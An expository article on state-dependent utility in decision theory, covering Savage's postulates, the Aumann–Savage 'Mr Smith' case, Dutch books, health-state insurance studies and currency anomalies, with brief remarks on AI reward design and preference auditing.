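# State-dependent utility and preference elicitation in AI agents

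## What is state-dependent utility?

An agent has state-dependent utility when the same payoff is worth more to it in some states of the world than in others. For example, most people would pay much more for an umbrella in the rain than in the sun. Kenneth Arrow brought such preferences into the theory of insurance in 1953. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, notes that insurance economists commonly let a person's utility depend on their health without any particular problem. State-dependent utility becomes a problem when someone tries to learn what the person believes. The usual method is to offer bets, and the appeal of a bet depends both on how likely the person thinks the event is and on how much the prize would be worth to them if it happened.

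Designers of AI agents write reward functions, which are rules for scoring what an agent brings about. If the score for the same outcome depends on an event, the designer has written a state-dependent utility. For example, a warehouse robot might earn ten points for delivering a parcel on a working day and one point on a holiday. Auditors have the reverse task: they try to infer a model's preferences from its choices. If a language model passes up a bet on some event, the choice could mean either that the model treats the event as unlikely or that it places little value on the prize if the event occurs.

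### States, payoffs and acts

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defines a state of the world as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An event is a set of states. How much detail is relevant depends on the decision. For someone deciding what to buy on the way to the park, rain and sun may be the only states needed. These are states of nature, which means the person is uncertain about them and cannot influence them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, "state" means the agent's current situation, which its own actions can change. Calling this the "environment state" helps avoid confusion.

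A payoff is what the agent receives, described without mentioning the state, such as an umbrella, an ice cream or $10. Savage calls this a "consequence" and lets the term cover anything that may happen to a person. An act assigns a payoff to every state. Savage illustrates this with a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth still in its shell. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is the act that gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Buying an umbrella on the way to the park is a constant act, because it gives an umbrella whether or not it rains. A voucher for an umbrella if it rains and an ice cream if it doesn't is also an act.

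Two further ingredients turn acts into numbers. The agent's probability p(s) measures how likely it thinks state s is, and its utility measures how much a payoff is worth to it. Suppose the numbers for the walk to the park are these:

| Payoff | Utility in rain | Utility in sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 10 | 1 |
| Ice cream | 4 | 4 |

Subjective expected utility theory ranks acts by their probability-weighted average utility. Write f for an act and f(s) for the payoff it gives in state s. The standard, state-independent formula is

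U(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. The state-dependent formula adds the state as a second argument of the utility function:

U(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s), s).

If the chance of rain is 0.5, the second formula gives the umbrella an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and the ice cream 4, so the person buys the umbrella. If the chance of rain drops to 0.2, the umbrella's expected utility falls to 2.8 and the person buys the ice cream. Under the state-independent formula, the weather forecast could never affect this choice, because the probabilities sum to one and an umbrella in every state therefore has the value u(umbrella) whatever they are.

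### Null events and Savage's postulates

Savage started from an agent's preferences among acts and asked which conditions, or postulates, those preferences must meet for some probability and some utility to reproduce them. Two of his postulates, P3 and P4, concern the role of the state. P3 relies on the idea of a preference *given* an event. We can find out whether someone prefers one act to another given rain by comparing two acts that differ only in what they give when it rains. Both give the same thing when it is sunny, so that part doesn't affect the comparison.

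An event is null when the payoffs the agent would receive there make no difference to its choices. Savage took this to mean that the agent considers the event "virtually impossible". But if the set of all states is null, he wrote, the sensible interpretation is that the person doesn't care what happens to him, and he excluded that case with a separate postulate. An agent can also be indifferent to its payoffs only in some states. Baccelli gives the example of an election expert who so dreads one candidate's victory that no sum of money would matter to her if he won. She won't bet any money on him, even though she expects him to win. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) makes the general point that zero probability and a utility that is constant across payoffs lead to the same behaviour.

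Under Savage's third postulate, P3, learning of an event never changes how the agent ranks payoffs. If it prefers x to y when it would get one or the other for certain, then it also prefers x to y given any event that is not null. Savage considered a person who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic, but not both. The person prefers the bathing suit, but would switch on hearing that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage argued that this only appears to violate P3, because owning a bathing suit is not a consequence in his sense, whereas a refreshing swim with friends is, as is sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Treating the umbrella the same way would mean replacing it with "staying dry" and "carrying an umbrella for nothing", which has drawbacks of its own.

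Savage's fourth postulate, P4, requires that an agent's preference about which of two events to stake a prize on not depend on what the prize is. Savage imagines a person holding a brown egg and a white egg, whom an experimenter offers a dollar for naming one that turns out to be good. If the person names the brown egg, Savage takes this to mean that they consider it more probably good. He adds that it would be unreasonable to switch eggs because the prize had dropped to a penny. Without P4, bets would not yield a single ordering of events from less to more probable. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (1999) extends Savage's theory to state-dependent utility using preference conditions that amount to his own system without P4.

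### Lotteries and horse lotteries

Savage's acts give a definite payoff in each state. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the theory by letting an act give a lottery in each state instead. A lottery is a gamble over payoffs with stated odds, such as a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing. An act that assigns a lottery to each state is called a horse lottery. For example, "a coin flip for $100 if it rains, $50 outright if it doesn't" is a horse lottery. The states are like the possible winners of a horse race, about which bettors hold their own opinions, and the lotteries are like roulette wheels, whose odds everybody knows.

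A lottery's odds do not depend on the agent's beliefs about the world, so the agent's choices between lotteries within a single state show its attitude to risk in that state, regardless of how likely it thinks the state is. The Anscombe-Aumann state-independence axiom, often called monotonicity, requires that if the agent prefers one lottery to another given one non-null state, it also prefers that lottery given every other non-null state.

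That one axiom covers the ground that Savage divided between P3 and P4. A certain payoff is itself a (trivial) lottery, so the agent must rank payoffs the same way everywhere, and it must also take the same risks everywhere. It still does not force utility to be the same in every state. Two utility functions rank all lotteries identically whenever one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so the axiom allows any utility of the form

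u(x, s) = a(s) · u(x) + b(s), with a(s) greater than zero.

The term b(s) measures how good or bad the state is in itself. It adds the same amount to every act's expected utility, so it never affects a choice. A person may dread the rain and still choose among acts exactly as if they didn't. The multiplier a(s) affects choices because it sets how much the payoffs in one state weigh against the payoffs in another. A large multiplier on a state affects choices in the same way as a high probability of that state.

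### Ranking, risk attitude and scale

A payoff can be worth something different in another state because the agent's ranking of payoffs changes, because its attitude to risk changes, or because only the scale of its utility changes. Baccelli separates these with a case that Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist wants to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. If she lives, the utility of money to him equals the number of dollars. The versions of the case differ in how he would value money if she died.

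Take an ascetic Mr Smith, who would renounce the world after her death and find money a burden. His ranking of payoffs reverses:

| Payoff | Utility if she lives | Utility if she dies |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $36 | 36 | −36 |
| $100 | 100 | −100 |

This violates P3, as do the umbrella and the ice cream, whose ranking also reverses with the weather. P4 still holds. If Mr Smith gives his wife a two-thirds chance of survival, a $100 prize staked on her survival is worth about 67 to him and the same prize staked on her death about −33, and he ranks the two bets the same way for every other prize. But the resulting ordering of events is useless. A bet on an impossible event pays nothing and is worth 0, which is more than −33, so his bets rank her death as less likely than an impossible event. Baccelli reports finding no earlier mention that P3 can fail while P4 holds. He recommends no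 longer describing P3 as the "ordinal" and P4 as the "cardinal" requirement of state-independence, as is common, because this suggests that anyone who satisfies P4 must also satisfy P3.

A cautious Mr Smith would still want money after her death but would lose his nerve. His utility in that state is the square root of the sum:

| Payoff | Utility if she lives | Utility if she dies |
|---|---|---|
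| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $9 | 9 | 3 |
| $36 | 36 | 6 |
| $100 | 100 | 10 |

More money is better in both columns, so P3 holds, but his attitude to risk differs between them. Offered $36 for certain or a coin flip for $100, he takes the coin flip if she lives (50 against 36) and the $36 if she dies (6 against 5). This time P4 fails. Suppose he gives her a 20 per cent chance of surviving. A $100 prize is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 to him if it is staked on her survival and 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it is staked on her death, so he stakes it on survival. A $9 prize is worth 1.8 on survival and 2.4 on death, so he stakes it on death. His belief is the same in both cases, yet the first bet implies that he thinks survival more likely and the second that he thinks death more likely. Baccelli adds that P4 is "obviously not" a demand of rationality here, since it would require a man to be equally cautious whether or not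 his wife has died.

The remaining Mr Smith is downhearted. He would carry on and enjoy everything half as much:

| Payoff | Utility if she lives | Utility if she dies |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $36 | 36 | 18 |
| $100 | 100 | 50 |

For the downhearted husband, only the multiplier a(s) changes, from 1 to one half. He ranks the sums the same way in both columns and takes the coin flip over the certain $36 in both (50 against 36, and 25 against 18). His Arrow-Pratt index −u″(x)/u′(x), the standard measure of risk aversion, is also unchanged because the factor of one half cancels, whereas the cautious husband's index rises from 0 to 1/(2x). The downhearted husband's preferences satisfy P3, P4 and the Anscombe-Aumann axiom.

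Mr Smith's case shows the difference between state-independent preferences and state-independent utility. An agent has state-independent preferences if it ranks payoffs, and lotteries over them, the same way in every state, as Mr Smith does. State-independent utility also requires each payoff to be worth the same amount in every state, which is not true for him. The postulates that decision theorists use to secure state-independence guarantee only the weaker condition. Baccelli suspects that theorists overlook the gap because, whenever a state-independent utility fits the preferences, they adopt it without asking whether others fit too. This convention can misrepresent Mr Smith's beliefs. Suppose he thinks his wife has an even chance of survival, and a bet that pays $100 if she lives is worth 50 to him, while one that pays $100 if she dies is worth 25. A decision theorist who assumes that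 money means the same to him either way will conclude that he puts her chance of survival at two in three.

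## May a rational agent value the same payoff differently in different states?

If Mr Smith's bets mislead the decision theorist, either Mr Smith is wrong to let the value of money depend on whether his wife survives, or the decision theorist is wrong to assume that he doesn't. The economist Jacques Drèze later printed Aumann's letter about the case as an appendix to one of his essays (Aumann 1987, *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*).

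### Savage's reply

Savage answered that the case misdescribes the payoffs. In his view, Mr Smith is choosing among things like "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", rather than among sums of money, and there is nothing odd about valuing different things differently. Savage had done the same in his book, when he replaced the bathing suit with a swim among friends. Formally, he replaces the set of payoffs X with X × S, the set of all payoff-state pairs.

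Redescribing the prizes removes the conflict with Savage's postulates. The cautious husband violated P4 because he staked a $100 prize on his wife's survival but a $9 prize on her death. After the redescription, a winning bet on survival pays "$100 and she lives", and a winning bet on death pays "$100 and she dies". P4 compares bets that offer the same prize on different events, and these two bets now offer different prizes.

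Including part of the state in the payoff is often sensible. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers someone who can walk to an appointment or take a bus, which will get them there early if traffic is light and late if it is heavy. It is natural to treat arriving early and arriving late as different payoffs, though both involve a bus ride. But under Savage's rule, every way of assigning consequences to states counts as an act. One such act gives "arriving early by bus" even in heavy traffic, which is far-fetched but imaginable, perhaps with a police escort. Another gives "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in every state, including those in which the operation fails. Baccelli objects that redescribing payoffs to include the state creates infinitely many impossible acts like this second one.

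Including the state in the description of each payoff creates impossible acts, which soon outnumber the possible ones. Suppose Mr Smith can receive $0, $36 or $100, and his wife either lives or dies. There are 3 × 3 = 9 acts, each assigning a payoff to each state. If each consequence also specifies whether his wife lives, the three payoffs become six consequences, and there are 6 × 6 = 36 acts. Of these, 27 are impossible because in at least one state they assign a consequence that contradicts it, such as receiving $100 with his wife alive in the state where she dies. With three states instead of two, only one act in 27 is possible.

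Savage's theory requires the agent to rank impossible options. P3 starts from how the agent ranks getting x in every state against getting y in every state, and if x is "$50 and she lives", that includes getting x in the state where she dies. A defender of Savage could say that Mr Smith can rank such options in his imagination, and perhaps he can. But we used bets to learn his beliefs from his choices, and nobody can offer him an impossible option, so his choices will never show how he ranks it.

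Baccelli's other objection is that redescription makes P3 and P4 impossible to violate, when they are supposed to be conditions that an agent's preferences might fail to meet. If every payoff's description includes its state, no payoff can occur in two states, so we can't ask whether the agent values it equally in both. That would rule out state-dependent utility everywhere, including in insurance economics.

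Savage's reply also gives little reason to call Mr Smith irrational. Savage allows him to value "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies" as differently as he likes, and disputes only how to represent this. Baccelli denies that rationality requires P4, on the grounds that P4 only keeps a measuring technique consistent. Theorists have relaxed that technique's assumptions before. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti could recover the beliefs of people who are indifferent to risk, and Savage extended the method to people with any attitude to risk, as long as they have the same one in every state.

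### Does state-dependence expose an agent to a sure loss?

Another way to show that Mr Smith is irrational would be to show that he is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that he would accept individually but that together lose him money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and de Finetti showed, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) summarises, that a bettor's prices are coherent, meaning safe from a Dutch book, exactly when they obey the axioms of probability.

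An agent thinks two states are equally likely. An extra dollar gives it 1 unit of utility in the first state and 0.5 in the second. How much will it pay for a ticket that returns $1 in the first state and nothing in the second?

The ticket is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the agent. It has to pay the price q in both states, so the price costs it q × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75q. The two are equal when q is 2/3. A ticket on the second state is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent will pay 1/3 for it. In general, with p(s) for the probability of a state and a(s) for the value of a dollar there,

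price of a $1 ticket on s = p(s) · a(s) / Σ p(t) · a(t),

where the sum runs over all the states t.

The prices 2/3 and 1/3 add up to 1. Suppose a bookmaker sells the agent m tickets on the first state and n on the second, where a negative number means the bookmaker buys. The agent pays 2m/3 + n/3 dollars and gets back m dollars in the first state or n dollars in the second. Its net gain is (m − n)/3 in the first state and −2(m − n)/3 in the second. Whenever one of these is negative, the other is positive, so no combination of tickets loses money in both states. If the agent instead paid 2/3 and 1/2, a bookmaker could sell it one ticket of each kind for about $1.17 and pay back only $1, so the agent would lose about $0.17 in either state.

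The agent's prices therefore pass the test, even though it believes that each state has a probability of 1/2. Using its beliefs as prices would be a mistake, because it would then refuse to pay 60 cents for a ticket on the first state. The ticket would add 0.5 to its expected utility, while paying 60 cents would subtract only 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

A bookmaker who shares the agent's beliefs can still make money from the agent on average. If the bookmaker charges $2/3 for a ticket on the first state and pays out $1 half the time, the expected profit is about 17 cents. The agent knowingly accepts this expected loss because the ticket moves money from the state where it values money less to the state where it values money more. People who buy insurance accept a similar trade, since insurers charge more than they expect to pay out.

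Prices that suggest an even chance can be just as misleading about what someone believes. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, describes someone who never minds swapping what they would get if an event happened for what they would get if it didn't. Their choices fit the natural reading, that they give the event a probability of 1/2 and value payoffs the same either way. The choices also fit a probability of 1/3, if payoffs are worth twice as much to them when the event happens.

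### Preferences that depend on the agent's own past

In these examples, the value of money depends on something the agent cannot influence. Preferences can also depend on what the agent already owns or has done, and then a different kind of argument applies.

Suppose someone has an ice cream when it starts to rain. They pay a trader 10 cents to swap it for an umbrella. When the sun comes out, they pay another 10 cents to swap back. They have an ice cream again and 20 cents less, but they stayed dry, and the trader can't make it rain to collect another fee.

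An agent that always prefers what it does not have will pay a cent to swap A for B, then another cent to swap B back for A. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money, which is called a money pump. The textbook version uses three goods and an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Money pumps work against these agents because each trade leaves the agent wanting to make the next one. Mr Smith's bets don't leave him wanting to make another, because they have no effect on the operation.

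An agent can care about what it already owns without being vulnerable to this pump. Someone who owns ten umbrellas will pay less for another than someone who owns none, and both can have consistent preferences about how many umbrellas to own. An agent that always prefers to keep what it has is also safe, because it never trades. A committee may behave like this if every member has a veto. One member blocks any move from A to B, and another blocks any move from B to A.

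An agent that has no firm preference between A and B, and is willing to swap either for the other, can lose money. It might start with A and a dollar, swap them for B, and then swap B for A without the dollar. Neither swap gave it something it liked less than what it had just given up, but it ended up a dollar poorer. It can avoid this loss by letting its choices depend on its past, remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse.

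### How much insurance should a person buy?

Buying insurance moves money from states in which things go well to states in which they go badly. *Heterogeneity in State-Dependent Utility* (Brown, Goda and McGarry, 2016) gives the standard result that, when insurance is fairly priced (the premium equals the expected payout), people should buy cover until an extra dollar is worth the same to them in every state. People who dislike risk and have state-independent utility should therefore end up with the same amount to spend in every state, while those whose utility depends on the state may want to spend more in some states than in others.

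Philip Cook and Daniel Graham applied this reasoning in 1977 to things that money can't replace, such as a family heirloom. A person who treasures an heirloom may still be right not to insure it if losing it would not make money more useful to them.

For health, De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence*, use the formula

U(C, S) = (1 + φ₁S) · ln C − φ₀S.

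C is the person's spending, and S is 0 in good health and 1 in bad health. The term φ₀ measures how bad it is to be ill, however much the person has to spend. It corresponds to b(s) in the Anscombe-Aumann framework and does not affect how much insurance to buy. The factor 1 + φ₁ is the multiplier a(s). If φ₁ is negative, a dollar is worth less to a sick person than to a healthy person who spends the same amount.

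For example, suppose someone has a 10 per cent chance of falling ill and will have an income of $100 a day if healthy and $60 if ill. Each dollar of cover costs 10 cents, which is the fair price. Under the formula, the best spending in illness is 1 + φ₁ times the spending in health, which gives these results:

| φ₁ | Cover bought | Spending if healthy | Spending if ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | $20 | $98 | $78 |
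| 0 | $40 | $96 | $96 |
| 0.2 | $59 | $94 | $113 |

All three people have the same belief about their risk. But an insurer who assumed that φ₁ was 0 for everyone would conclude that the person who bought $20 of cover believes their chance of illness is about 8 per cent.

### Does illness change the value of money?

Economists have tried to find out which row of the table describes real people. They can study people who are already ill. Because these people know which state they are in, their beliefs about its probability no longer complicate the analysis. The main difficulty is measuring how much they value money.

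The best-known attempt to measure how health changes the value of money is *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, 2013). It uses the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that follows older Americans over time. The paper approximates utility by whether people said they had been happy for most of the past week, spending by long-run income, and health by the number of chronic diseases. It then compares how illness affects the happiness of people with different incomes. If richer people are happier than poorer people when healthy, and the gap shrinks when both fall ill, then income adds less to the well-being of the sick.

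Finkelstein and colleagues found that money is worth less to people in bad health. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases was associated with a fall of 10 to 25 per cent, relative to someone with no chronic disease, in the marginal utility of consumption (the value of a little extra spending). The result held across many variations of the analysis, and they could clearly reject the hypothesis that health makes no difference. However, the estimate relies on answers to a question about happiness as a proxy for utility. It could be wrong if illness changes how people answer that question and the change differs between rich and poor.

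Kools and Knoef's *Health and consumption preferences* found that in Europe, by contrast, money is worth more in bad health. It estimated how much more or less income people need after a health shock to keep the same material well-being. A working-paper version, *Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption*, puts the effect at 0.284 for people who have difficulty with everyday activities. If this number corresponds to φ₁ in the formula above, a sick person's multiplier is about 1.28. A thesis chapter on the same research, also called *Health and Consumption Preferences*, found that money is worth less to people with cognitive limitations. This could be because money can pay for a stairlift or a carer, but does less to restore the enjoyment that memory loss takes away.

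De Donder and colleagues think income may explain some of the disagreement. In data on older Europeans, they find that bad health makes money worth less to people on low incomes and more to people at the very top. They suggest that richer people can adapt by paying for restaurant deliveries and help at home, while poorer people have fewer ways to adjust. If they are right, a study's average result will depend partly on the incomes of the people in its sample.

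The direction of the effect they find is easier to interpret than its size. In their model, μ is the factor by which a sick person's income would have to change to give the same material well-being as in good health. It equals C raised to the power −φ₁/(1 + φ₁), where C is the person's planned spending. If C is €20,000 and φ₁ is −0.1, μ is about 3 when spending is measured in euros and about 1.4 when it is measured in thousands of euros. Changing the unit changes only the additive part of the utility function, which has no effect on choices. Both values are above 1, so both imply that money is worth less in bad health, but with the first a sick person would need about three times the income, and with the second about 40 per cent more.

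Other researchers have asked people how they would divide money between a future in which they are healthy and one in which they are disabled. *Fit to consume* (Leive and Sun, 2025) reviews two such surveys. John Ameriks and colleagues found in 2020 that people wanted more to spend when disabled. Brown and colleagues found large differences between people, which age, income and other standard characteristics did little to explain. Their respondents also valued money more when they imagined a disability that stopped them working than one that required long-term care. That contrast comes from a single survey, so differences between studies can't easily explain it.

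Leive and Sun themselves studied spending, using 55 rounds of a monthly survey of older people in Singapore between 2015 and 2019, with a sample of 12,742. They built a health index from chronic conditions and followed how each person's spending changed with the index. When the index fell by one standard deviation, spending on non-durable goods fell by 10 per cent, with sharp drops in food, eating out and holidays.

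Sick people might spend less because they get less enjoyment from spending, or because illness has left them short of money. To find out which, Leive and Sun compared people with large and small balances in their compulsory medical savings accounts. Both groups cut back by similar amounts. This suggests that their preferences had changed, because a shortage of money should have made people with small balances cut back more. Leive and Sun estimate that the marginal utility of consumption is 3.5 per cent higher for each standard deviation of better health. They derived this number from spending by making assumptions about risk aversion, patience and the chances of future illness and death, so the estimate still depends on how they treat uncertainty about the future.

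Leive and Sun's simulation of retirement saving shows the same difficulty in telling preferences apart. Someone who expects to get less enjoyment from spending in old age should spend more while still healthy and, by their estimates, save 1.4 per cent less for retirement. An economist who saw this and assumed that health made no difference to how much people enjoy spending would underestimate the person's aversion to risk.

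## Why do choices alone not separate beliefs from utilities?

Mr Smith thinks his wife has a one-half chance of survival but bets as if it were two-thirds. Offering him more bets wouldn't help a decision theorist work out which probability he believes, because all of Mr Smith's choices would fit both.

### Changing the belief and keeping the choices

Suppose an agent gives every state a positive probability p(s), and u(x, s) is the utility of payoff x in state s. Pick any other positive probabilities q(s) that add up to one, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s):

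v(x, s) = [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x, s).

An agent with the belief q and the utility v gives an act f the expected utility

Σ q(s) · v(f(s), s) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s), s) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s), s).

The q(s) cancels in every state, leaving f's original expected utility. This holds for every act, so the two agents rank all acts the same way.

For example, the person on the way to the park gave rain a probability of 0.5. To change this to 0.2, we multiply their utilities by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in rain and by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in sun:

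| Chance of rain | Payoff | Utility in rain | Utility in sun | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Umbrella | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | Ice cream | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | Umbrella | 25 | 0.625 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | Ice cream | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |

The second person thinks rain is less likely, but everything they receive matters more to them when it rains. Both people buy the umbrella, and both assign an expected utility of 7 to the voucher that gives an umbrella in rain and an ice cream in sun.

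Choices determine the product p(s) · u(x, s), which Baccelli calls a state-indexed value, up to the unit of measurement and a constant in each state. They don't determine the probability p(s) and the utility u(x, s) separately, just as the area of a rectangle doesn't determine its length and width.

The statistician Herman Rubin reached the same result in 1987 from much weaker assumptions than Savage's. An agent that satisfies Rubin's axioms still acts as if it maximised expected utility, but the axioms do not separate its utility from its prior, the probabilities it starts with. The same problem arises in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), which studies decision-makers who care about what would have happened under other options. A high value can mean either that the decision-maker thinks a state is likely or that they care a lot about what happens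 there. The paper avoids this problem by having the decision-maker rank probability distributions over outcomes directly.

The cancellation relies on the expected-utility formula. Some rival theories let an agent hold a set of probability distributions and judge each act by the distribution that gives it the lowest expected utility. If we rescale every distribution in the set with the same multipliers, some will usually no longer add up to one. Baccelli at first thought that state-dependent utility was as much of a problem for these theories as for expected utility, but later argued that it is less of a problem for them.

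Under expected utility, a choice can fit a very wide range of beliefs. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, considers a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness but may recover within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed.

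If she buys the insurance, she will be $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. Suppose she is neutral towards risk and a dollar is worth g times as much to her if he recovers. Her indifference means that p × g × 10,000 = (1 − p) × 90,000, where p is her probability that he will recover. Solving for p gives 9/(9 + g):

| Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to if he doesn't (g) | Her belief that he will recover |
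|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 10% |

An insurer who assumes that g is 1 will conclude that she is confident he will recover, when she may have almost given up hope.

### Dollars and yen

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in which the beliefs inferred from an agent's bets depend on the currency of the bets. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first of three states, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. The agent thinks the states are equally likely and values an extra dollar the same in each.

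If we offer the agent bets in dollars, it will pay up to 33⅓ cents for a ticket that returns $1 if a given state occurs, whichever state we choose. Its bets therefore imply a probability of 1/3 for each state.

Now suppose we offer the agent bets in yen. A ticket that returns 100 yen in the first state is worth $1 there, so it is worth 1/3 of a dollar to the agent on average. The agent pays for the ticket in yen whichever state occurs, and a yen is worth (1/100 + 1/125 + 1/150)/3 = 0.00822 dollars to it on average. It will therefore pay up to 0.3333/0.00822 = 40.54 yen. The same calculation gives 32.43 yen for a ticket on the second state and 27.03 yen for the third.

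| State | Yen per dollar | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| Second | 125 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| Third | 150 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so a bookmaker who deals in a single currency cannot construct a Dutch book. A bookmaker who deals in both cannot construct one either, so the agent is coherent. Suppose the bookmaker sells the agent a 100-yen ticket on the first state for 40.54 yen and buys a $1 ticket on the same state from the agent for 33⅓ cents. The two payouts cancel, because $1 is worth 100 yen in that state. The bookmaker is left with the difference between the two prices, which is a gain of about 7.2 cents in the first state but a loss of about 0.9 cents in the second and 6.3 cents in the third.

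To replace the dollar probabilities with the yen probabilities without changing the agent's choices, we have to multiply its utilities by 0.822 in the first state, 1.028 in the second and 1.233 in the third. A yen then has a utility of 0.00822 in every state, and a dollar, which used to have the same utility in every state, has more utility in the later ones. The beliefs we infer therefore depend on which currency we assume has constant utility, and bets paid in gold or bread could give different beliefs again.

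We know the dollar column is right only because we stipulated it in the example. An economist who saw only the bets could not tell which column is right. The agent might live in the United States and buy everything in dollars, which would be a good reason to prefer the dollar column, but the economist could not learn this from the bets.

Allowing payoffs in both currencies would still not separate the agent's beliefs from its utilities. The agent would prefer 110 yen to $1 in the first state, where 110 yen is worth $1.10, but would prefer $1 in the second, where 110 yen is worth 88 cents. This reversal violates P3, so no state-independent utility fits the agent's preferences.

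The same issue arises in statistics, where researchers often choose the decision with the smallest expected loss. In *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011) point out that statisticians generally treat losses as pure numbers, and ask what happens when losses have a unit. Suppose one decision loses 10 in the first state, another loses 11 in the third, and neither loses anything otherwise. If the losses are in dollars, the agent prefers the first decision, because its expected loss is $3.33 and the second's is $3.67. If they are in yen, it prefers the second, because 11 yen is worth 7.3 cents in the third state, while 10 yen is worth 10 cents in the first.

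In *When No Price Is Right* (2022), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues relax the assumption of state-independence in their own theory of preference. They argue that this matters particularly in finance, where exchange rates and the relative prices of goods can differ between states.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage had described a similar anomaly in *The Foundations of Statistics*. Nobody can describe a decision in full detail, so people work with a simplified version that he called a small world. Each of its states combines many more detailed states. Each payoff may also involve uncertainty that the small world leaves out, so that in a fuller description it would be an act.

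Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to approve a company's new drug, and someone offers an investor bets that pay in the company's shares. The investor thinks the probability of approval is 1/2. After approval, a share will be worth $50 if a rival's drug fails and $10 if it succeeds, and the investor thinks these two outcomes are equally likely. After rejection, a share will be worth $10. The investor values every dollar equally.

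A small world for these bets might leave out the rival, have two states, "approved" and "rejected", and describe payoffs as numbers of shares. A bet that pays one share on approval is worth 0.5 × $30 = $15 to the investor, and one that pays a share on rejection is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5. The investor prefers more shares to fewer in both states and prefers to bet on approval however many shares are at stake, so P3 and P4 hold. But the investor's choices among bets in shares imply a probability of 3/4 for approval, while choices among bets in dollars would imply 1/2.

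Savage knew that a small world could satisfy all his postulates and still give the wrong probabilities. He thought this was unlikely to mislead people in practice, but admitted he had no usable test for it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that this anomaly has the same cause as the currency anomaly. The small world treats "one share" as a constant payoff, while the fuller description treats "one dollar" as constant. The fuller description is itself a small world if it leaves out anything that affects what a dollar will buy.

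### Which of Mr Smith's bets give a warning?

Baccelli has four versions of Mr Smith, including a devastated husband to whom nothing would matter if his wife died. In every version, $x has a utility of x if she lives. They differ in its utility if she dies:

| Husband | Utility of $x if she dies | Postulate violated | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | P4 | Which outcome looks more likely depends on the prize |
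| Ascetic | −x | P3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | None | She is certain to live |
| Downhearted | x/2 | None | She is more likely to live than she really seems to him |

The cautious and ascetic husbands violate a postulate, so a decision theorist who asks enough questions will detect the violation. For instance, the ascetic husband turns down a free ticket that pays $100 if his wife dies, although anyone who always wanted more money would accept it.

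If the decision theorist offers the cautious husband only $100 prizes, the problem is easy to miss because his bets will look consistent. He staked the $100 on his wife surviving, which would suggest he thought she was more likely to live than die, but he gave her a 20 per cent chance of survival.

A warning that utility depends on the state doesn't reveal the agent's true belief either. Baccelli imagines an agent for whom $x is worth x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. This agent violates both P3 and P4, two of Savage's postulates. Baccelli knows of only one theorem, published by Brian Hill in 2009, that recovers a probability in Savage's framework when both postulates fail. The theorem replaces them with weaker conditions, which this agent also violates.

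The other two husbands give no warning at all. They satisfy every postulate, and Savage's method assigns each of them a definite, wrong belief.

### Two kinds of null event

The devastated husband will pay nothing for a ticket that returns $100 if his wife dies. He will pay up to $100 for a ticket that returns $100 if she lives, because money matters to him only if she lives, and in that case he gets it back. A man certain she would live would offer the same prices.

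Her death is a null event for both men. Baccelli calls a null event "cognitively null" if the agent thinks it is impossible and "conatively null" if the agent doesn't care what it receives if the event happens. Savage's method treats every null event as cognitively null. Ordinary choices cannot distinguish the two kinds, but preferences over hypothetical options can. An AI designer can create the same ambiguity by making the reward constant once an event has happened, so that the agent acts as if it thought the event were impossible ("effective disbelief").

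Savage could not have ruled out conatively null events by extending the postulate that excludes an agent indifferent to everything. If the agent had to prefer some payoff to another given every event, it could not consider any event impossible. This requirement would also contradict the rest of Savage's theory, which has infinitely many states and implies that each one alone is null, much as a dart has zero probability of hitting any exact point on a board.

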